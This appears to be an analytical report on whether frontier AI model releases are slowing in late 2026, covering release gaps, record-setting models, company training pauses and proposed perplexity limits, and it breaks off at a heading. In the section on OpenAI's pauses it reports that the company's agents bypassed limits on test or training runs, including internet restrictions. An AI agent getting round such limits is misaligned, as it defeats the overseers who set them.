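# Whether the frontier model release cycle is ending, and what that means for forecasts of AI mathematical ability

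## What a release cycle is and what its end could mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best measured capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of the frontier models discussed here. Each company repeatedly trains, tests and publicly launches a new model to replace its best one, a process called the release cycle. During 2026, a new model launched every few weeks and mathematics scores rose with each round, so forecasters could treat the launches as a steady supply of data.

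By December 2026 that supply looks less certain. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI has just launched GPT-6.2. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but has postponed its next big training run from November to January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, has almost no problems left for a new model to solve. Anyone forecasting AI's mathematical ability in 2027 may soon see results level off, and will have to decide whether models have stopped improving, companies have stopped releasing them, or there is only a temporary gap between releases.

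### From training run to launch

Work on a new model begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that this stage alone can take months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips. A company can lose time here by waiting for chips or deciding not to start. Outsiders see almost none of pretraining. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's postponement, rightly notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one.

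Outside estimates are correspondingly rough. In *GPT-6*, a running timeline of OpenAI's models, Alan Thompson (2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra was pretrained from about January to July 2026. A July finish is hard to reconcile with other entries on the same timeline. OpenAI's chief executive was demonstrating Astra to officials in Washington around the end of July, and on 1 August the company credited an internal version of it with new mathematical results.

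After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the company gives the model tasks and rewards successful answers or actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the company's models learning at this stage to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, skills that make up much of what mathematics requires. A company can repeat this stage on a finished base, with new tasks and better grading, without repeating pretraining. Updates can therefore come weeks apart, while a new base takes many months.

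Safety testing can then delay a model that is otherwise ready. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its next model, Astra. Under the company's risk framework, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. Astra launched about four weeks after the announcement. Testing also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated that one portion of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of roughly 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia GPU.

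A company's staff use a model before the public does, largely to write code and run experiments. With Astra, OpenAI set conditions on this internal use too. The model had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it follows its instructions and stays within the limits on its access, and then go through a period of restricted use before staff at large could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

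The launch took weeks. Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days, while OpenAI dates the global rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October. A forecaster's release date for a model can therefore vary by more than a month, depending on which stage of the launch they count.

Outside measurement comes last in the cycle, so most scores on launch day are the company's own, obtained under favourable settings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score the company's models reached at any level of effort and warns that the consumer product may give slightly different answers. Such figures can also be wrong. Nineteen days after launch, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

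The time between the end of training and public release has varied widely. According to Thompson's timeline, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, while GPT-5.5 finished in March 2026 and came out on 23 April. Knowing when a model finished training would therefore still leave its release date uncertain by about half a year, and the new safety gates probably make a longer delay more likely.

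### The public and the internal frontier

Companies test models and use them internally before launch, so the best model available to outsiders (the public frontier) usually trails the best model a company is using internally (the internal frontier). The gap was at least a month for Astra, since OpenAI reported mathematical results from an internal version on 1 August. It was longer for Anthropic's Mythos. According to a post by Amodei cited in Tech Trenches, Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

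Some models are never released. In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, "later this year", but the phrase then disappeared from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes two explanations. Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote instead that Anthropic had finished Opus, that it performed well, and that the company used it internally to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Prices made this second explanation plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from its previous Opus and $15 from Sonnet, so if the smaller model could gain most of the larger one's ability, there was little reason to sell the larger one.

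On the first account capability had stalled, and on the second it had moved indoors. The release calendar was equally consistent with both.

### Three things that could be ending

"The release cycle is ending" could mean the end of a round of launches, a base-model generation, or the practice of releasing models publicly.

In the mildest version, the large companies have each released their new models, and the next ones are months away. Outsiders would see a cluster of launches and then a period without new frontier models, while cheaper variants and product features kept arriving. Autumn 2026 fits this pattern so far. The length of the gap depends mostly on pretraining. If Thompson's rough dates for Astra are right, it launched about eight months after pretraining began. On that schedule, a model that starts pretraining in January 2027 would be released around September. The wait could well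 be shorter, because companies overlap their projects and a rival's run may be further along. Either way, the forecast is a flat period followed by a jump, and the flat period is not evidence of a slowdown.

A base-model generation is a larger unit that includes all the models descended from one large pretraining run, including later updates and smaller variants. Reinforcement learning draws out abilities that the base model can support, but further rounds may eventually add little. Developers could then release models as often as before, but top scores would rise slowly, and developers would emphasize price and speed in their announcements. A generation that seems finished may still improve, however, because better training methods can produce new gains from an old base model.

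Companies could also keep training their best models but stop releasing them, or release them rarely. They might do this because they fear misuse or theft, because a regulator requires it, or because a model is worth more inside the company than on sale. There would then be few or no launches, but other evidence of progress would continue to appear, such as research results from unreleased models and the findings of evaluators with inside access. For example, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came out weeks before Anthropic announced its training delay. Companies have not generally stopped releasing models, though.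 Anthropic postponed some launches but still released new models in November.

Any one of the three can end without the others because they have different causes. The round depends on a training calendar, the generation on the returns to further work on one base, and the practice on a company's judgment of risk and profit. A company with an exhausted base could still launch something every month and compete on price, while another could launch nothing even though it had finished a much stronger model.

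### GPT-6 as one generation with many launches

OpenAI's GPT-6 family shows why the number of launches is a poor measure of frontier progress. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol together. OpenAI presented only the first and last of these five launches as bringing a new top model. The other three mainly offered existing ability at a lower price. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly equal to Astra at a fifth of the token price, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports the company's claim that Luna, at higher effort, matched the factual accuracy of the older GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity. Most of these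 models therefore don't belong on a plot of frontier ability.

It is not clear that the whole family shares a base model, despite the common name. OpenAI describes how it trained Sol and Luna in one sentence of the system card, writing that they "use the same types of data and training" as Astra. That would be true if all three came from one pretraining run, perhaps with the large model teaching the smaller ones, or if OpenAI had pretrained each size separately. For the later update, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes training aimed at clearer slides, spreadsheets and documents, along with lower token use. Such gains usually come from training after pretraining, which suggests that the update uses an old base model but doesn't establish it.

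Version numbers don't reliably show when OpenAI has changed the base model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 "a new base, as a new pre-train" in a remark quoted by Thompson, so the base changed in the middle of the GPT-5 series. According to The Information, a month before Astra's launch OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call it GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. OpenAI also seems to use "generation" to mean a version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes its policy of retiring models "two generations back", under which it is withdrawing GPT-5.6 on 23 December. Treating the GPT-6 models as one base-model generation is reasonable, but it is an inference.

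Even if it is correct, OpenAI's figures are mixed and don't show that the generation has given most of what it can. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, Astra scored 5.7 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The update, GPT-6.2 Astra, added another 5.2 at less than a third of the cost, so it brought almost as much as the new generation had. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at a computer's command line, Astra gained 42 points over GPT-5.6 Sol and the update added only 9 more, partly because a model at 65% has less room to improve than one at 22%. OpenAI chose these tests for its announcement, and neither is a mathematics test.

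### Four ways to measure mathematical ability

Researchers measure what models can do in mathematics in four main ways:

- Fixed-answer tests, such as FrontierMath, set problems whose answers the authors already know, and a program compares the model's answer with theirs.
- Competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, supply fresh problems written for human contestants, and markers grade the model's written solutions.
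- Open problems are questions that no mathematician has yet answered, as when OpenAI announced a proof, made with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240.
- Machine-checked proofs are arguments in a programming language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step.

These measures depend on public releases to different degrees. Outside testers can run a fixed-answer test on any public model, so the record of scores grows with public releases and would largely stop if they stopped. The top scores have little room to rise anyway, because Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. A successor can beat that by at most 2.4 points, whether it comes from a new base or an old one. Solutions to open problems can come from a model that nobody outside the company has used, as OpenAI's did in August, so they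 could keep appearing through a long gap between launches. But the company then decides which problems to attempt and which results to publish, so a few months without published solutions would be hard to interpret too.

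## Release dates and the gaps between record-setting models

A gap between launches is evidence of a slowdown only if it is longer than usual. Estimates of the usual gap in 2025, based on public release dates, range from four days between launches to about seven weeks between record-setting releases. A record-setting release is a public model that scores higher than every earlier public model on a stated measure. A month-long gap would look alarming by the first estimate but normal by the second.

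### Many launches, few records

The broadest count is in Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which was compiled by software from public websites and has not been verified. It uses Mehmet Baykar's online tracker, which lists 223 language models that ten developers released between June 2018 and July 2026. The tracker lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025, and 55 in the first seven months of 2026, which is an annual rate of about 94.

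*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) uses a stricter count, which includes only flagship models from seven companies and treats a family launched on one day as a single release. By this count, there were 12 releases in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 29 days to 14 and then to 8.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted only records. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, and Epoch worked out which model had the highest score at each point since GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led for almost a year. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The dates and scores in Epoch's data give this sequence:

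| Reached the top | Model | Company | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 98 |
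| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 49 |
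| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | unfinished |

The last row is doubtful. Epoch's total of 17 matches a count that includes Fable 5, but the scores published with it put Fable 5 at 161.00, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29, and Epoch names GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. Epoch recalculates its scores as new results come in, so a narrow record can later disappear. If this one does, and the next model to pass GPT-5.5 Pro was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched on 9 July, one gap of 77 days would replace two gaps of 47 and 30 days.

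Even with Fable 5 included, the pace of new records has increased much less than the pace of launches. Models set six records in 2024 and seven in 2025, while launches on Baykar's tracker rose by half and Segreto's count of flagships doubled. Most of the additional launches set no record. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but the contest was less close than that suggests, because in eight of those cases OpenAI overtook its own model.

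### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The release therefore counts as two launches by product name but one by underlying model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* groups releases more broadly, by model family. It examines business use around the release of three families, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, between April and November 2026. OpenAI launched general-purpose models on at least seven separate days in that period.

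Anyone counting releases also has to decide which updates are big enough to include. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. He had argued that if AI was already helping to build AI, even slightly, the companies benefiting should be releasing products faster, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts counted major releases from early 2023 to June 2026 and left out minor updates. In the final twelve months, Anthropic had six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled over the period, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts judged that the other three were not accelerating, though Google had a burst of releases near the end.

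The counts are so small that one or two decisions about which models to include can change the result. Epoch's data contain at least ten release dates for OpenAI models in the twelve months for which SwiftAlerts counted five. They also include Muse Spark, a Meta model from April 2026, although SwiftAlerts wrote that Meta had shipped no frontier model since April 2025. The trend toward shorter gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI probably holds after such corrections, because Segreto found it too. OpenAI's average gap fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in early 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 and then 29. This trend doesn't show that AI sped up the releases. SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curve.

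Segreto's figures also show that new models arrive more often when more companies join, even if no company speeds up. If eight companies each launch a model every 40 days, a new one arrives every five days on average. Segreto extends the industry trend to a new frontier model every day by about 2029, but gives good reasons to distrust that result. Part of the speed-up came from the growing number of companies, and part came from companies releasing small updates instead of saving everything for one large launch, a change they can make only once.

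The choice of measure matters most when judging whether records are slowing. Keenable reports the average of the five latest gaps between benchmark leaders, using a chronology from the website Temperature2, which ranks models on a single index and has had 27 leaders. The average was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 by July 2026. The five gaps cover a different length of time at each date, which affects the apparent sharp acceleration and the slowdown that seems to follow. The 2024 figure covers about two years, reaching back to 2022 and including GPT-4's long lead, while the 2025 figure covers only 79 days in a single autumn of frequent records. The average rose in 2026 once that autumn's gaps had dropped out of it.

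The same calculation on Epoch's dates gives 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 by July 2026, a gradual shortening with no collapse or rebound. The sign of slowing disappears when the index changes, so it is too weak to use in a forecast.

Dating models by announcement instead of release can change which ones set records. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Epoch uses release dates, which are closer to the public frontier, while announcement dates are closer to the labs' internal frontier. If Epoch had used announcement dates, o1 would have led for 15 days instead of 98, Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led, and o3 would have led for 172 days. This assumes that the o3 model OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released.

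### How long a silence has to last

Epoch's series is the most useful one for judging a silence, because a forecaster mainly wants to know when the frontier will next move. Leaving out GPT-4's unusual first year, it contains 16 completed gaps between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, which add up to 831 days. The median gap is 48 days, the mean is 52 and the longest is 98. (Without the doubtful Fable 5 record, the median is 49 and the other two figures barely move.)

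One gap in four lasted more than 60 days, so two months without a new record is not unusual. The longest gap was 98 days, or 14 weeks. If the next gap comes from the same distribution as the previous 16, the chance that it will be the longest of all 17 is one in 17, or about 6%. A gap therefore becomes unusual enough to count as evidence that something has changed at roughly 98 days.

Forecasters are also likely to be looking during a long gap, because long gaps take up more of the calendar. The three longest make up less than a fifth of the gaps but cover 278 of the 831 days, a third of the total. To find the average length of the gap around a randomly chosen date, one has to weight each gap by its own length:

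(40² + 34² + 38² + … + 47²) / 831 = 51,493 / 831 ≈ 62 days

On a random day, half of that gap has passed on average, so we should expect the last record to be about a month old and the next to be about a month away.

There is a case for a stricter threshold, because the three longest gaps all fell between June 2024 and March 2025 and no later gap has exceeded 61 days. A forecaster who trusts only the ten most recent gaps could start to wonder whether the cycle is ending after about nine weeks without a record-setting model.

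The recent gaps are short partly because Epoch counts any increase in score, however small, as a new record. GPT-5 Pro took the lead in October 2025 with 150.48 against GPT-5's 150.00, although the confidence interval around each score is nine or ten points wide. Without that record, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, from August until Gemini 3 Pro in November, which is longer than o1 led. Fourteen weeks is therefore a safer threshold, though still an approximate one.

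### The gap that has not finished

The most recent gap in any such list is always incomplete. A forecaster who treats the days so far as a finished gap will make the pace look faster than it is, because that number can only grow. Leaving the gap out can hide a slowdown. Keenable's five-gap average, for instance, changes only when a new leader appears, so it would stay at 28 days through a year without one.

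The current gap is best recorded as "at least" so many days and compared only with past gaps that lasted at least as long. After 25 days without a record, 14 of the 16 past gaps are still relevant. Their median length is 52 days, so a reasonable guess is that the next record is about four weeks away. After 62 days, only three are left, and they ended 22, 34 and 36 days later. In this small sample, the remaining wait was about a month in both cases, so having already waited two months was no sign that a record was about to arrive.

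Slow testing can make a gap between records look longer than it is. Epoch can score a new model only after enough benchmark results exist for it, so a model may have set a record weeks before it appears on the chart. If no new record appears in the days after a launch, the results may just not be in yet.

### The launches of autumn 2026

The companies' own pages confirm most of the launches since September. OpenAI's release list dates its models up to GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives 17 November for GPT-6.2. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 is dated 9 November. *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (Parekh, 2026) described Fable 5.1 as already released on 2 September. The date for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, 2026).

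Google's dates need more care because it announces models before most people can use them. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, when only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and opened general access 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Argon's introduction two weeks before Carbon's. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) confirms November as the month for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the exact days for Hydrogen and Neon.

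| Date in 2026 | Launch | Company |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI |
| Mid-October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (limited access) | Google |
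| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (general access) | Google |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

These dates don't show a slowdown. October was fairly quiet, and on 8 November someone could have argued that the pace was dropping, but all three large American companies then put new top models on general sale within nine days.

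OpenAI's releases show no slowing trend if GPT-5.3 Codex, a model built for coding, is excluded. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the gaps between its other top models were 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. Including Codex splits the first gap into 56 and 28 days. The first three gaps then average 44 days and the last three 69, which makes releases appear to be slowing. At Anthropic, Fable 5.1 came about twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 just under ten weeks after that.

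Fewer of these launches set records. Mynavi News reports that on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57. The original Astra scored about the same as Sol, so GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new top model, clearly improved on its predecessor. But it came out eight days after Fable 5.2, which has a higher score.

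Even that ranking depends on the settings. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort, and one setting lower it ties with its rivals at 62. Carbon's place also depends on which date is used. It might have counted as a record when Google announced it on 28 October, but Fable 5.2 had been out for a day by the time the public could use Carbon.

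News since then has been minor. HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a summary of a Business Insider Japan article, reports that OpenAI added GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's chat window on 23 November and that some users were testing Grok 4.8. Fable 5.2's record is therefore still the last in the table for the Artificial Analysis index. By 4 December it had stood for 25 days, about half the median gap in Epoch's series. Epoch's gaps come from a different index and are only a rough guide to this one, but by that guide a December and January without a new record would be well within the normal range. The current gap would pass nine weeks in mid-January 2027 and 14 weeks in mid-February.

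Training decisions also take time to affect release dates. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, five months before its launch, so much of the work behind the November releases was probably under way by the summer. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run therefore came too late to prevent any of the autumn releases.

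## Delays, pauses and withheld models in the companies' own statements

A launch reflects decisions a company made months earlier, so the first evidence of a longer gap should come from company announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced several slowdowns in 2026, and news reports often call all of them "pauses", although the companies stopped different things. Halting a training run delays the next model. Withholding a finished model leaves the public frontier where it is while the company's internal frontier keeps advancing. Limiting what staff may do with a new model slows the research behind later models, and outsiders may see no effect for a long time.

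| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Kind of limit | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training | Two weeks; largest run on hold to 28 August |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Training and internal use | No date given |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI | Launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra launched 17 November |
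| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Training | January at the earliest |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Release | Open |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new top model in capability research | Internal use | 14 days after training |

### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its agents had bypassed the limits on a test or training run. In August it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra launched six days later, so the August pause left no visible gap in the release record.

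The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Coding agents need tools for most of what they do, so this probably slowed internal research too.

It is unclear how long the September pause lasted. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but neither NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) nor Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) gives a date for when training resumed. OpenAI published test results when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had presumably resumed testing its most capable models by 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause began. Training could have resumed later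 if OpenAI had already done most of the work on GPT-6.2 by September.

OpenAI also held back a model. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company gave up on launching Astra's successor in September after it did worse in safety tests. This was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, according to Reuters. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it, the public waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better OpenAI model, depending on the planned release date in October. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety decision delaying an advance in the public frontier, and the delay was no longer than an ordinary gap between records.

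Some of the extra caution will recur with every model. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability substantially. He accepted that this would make progress slower than it could be, but added that pacing did not mean stopping (Free Press Journal, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). OpenAI also moved staff, and Greg Brockman said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). Those engineers run products and systems, so the pause may have slowed research on new models by much less than a quarter.

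### Anthropic's postponed run and its hold on releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in two essays. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) defends a strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company that builds carefully and still succeeds pressures its rivals to copy its practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He admits the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes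 companies can build it safely. So he proposes a law to slow it down. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how quickly companies may use AI to build its successors. It would also let authorities block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety improvements.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", because its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong). He wrote that no security incident prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports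 that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If Amodei is not satisfied by January, he will extend the delay.

If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic had planned to start the run no earlier than 20 November, six weeks before 1 January, and the run was at most ten days late on the day of the essay. On that reading, most of the delay was still to come, and the essay announced a plan more than a sacrifice already made. Business Today's *Stop training new models* had mentioned postponed pretraining a few days earlier, so Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay.

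The hold on releases is harder to interpret, because neither Scripps News nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains what counts as a new frontier model. Freedom Bunker reports that the hold will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, and Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to launches inside and outside the company. But Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general sale only three weeks before. Ordinary updates can continue if the hold covers only models well beyond Fable 5.2, but not if it covers anything better than Fable 5.2. At the ten-to-twelve-week pace of Anthropic's last two updates, the next would arrive between 18 January and 1 February 2027. A launch around then would favour the narrow reading, while the broad one would become more likely if there were still no launch well into February.

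Anthropic is also experimenting with a limit on internal use. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on future models, with safety research exempt. It can still use the previous model for that research, so it gives up only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which could have a much larger effect. Under a 90-day rule, a company that produced a new top model every three months would always have to do this research with its second-newest model.

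### Proposals for a limit on capability

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of brake, an industry-wide limit on the models themselves. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies define the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, one takes text that the model has not seen and averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

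L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(correct token)

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better prediction. e^(−L) is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the losses that Pachocki published and the abilities he associates with them. The middle column below converts the losses, assuming natural logarithms.

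| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | After an upgrade, a model began to answer open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | More new abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

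Companies would commit not to pass an agreed limit until they had better ways of understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. On 30 November Altman and Brockman extended the idea by calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

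Neither proposal binds anyone yet. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for violations. Exame adds that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation of where new abilities may appear, and that Pachocki does not propose it as the limit. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants the law to set the rules, while OpenAI's leaders would rely on an agreement among companies.

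Perplexity also has weaknesses as a basis for rules. OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Even comparisons between OpenAI's own models may mislead. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can hide real improvement.

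For mathematics, the more important limitation is that perplexity covers only pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pretraining. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in that period. Mathematical scores could therefore rise even under a strict limit on perplexity, and the limit would give companies a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning. A forecaster who expects the industry to adopt such a limit in 2027 should lower the odds of a big new base model, but not assume that mathematical ability will stop improving.

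### How much the companies have really slowed

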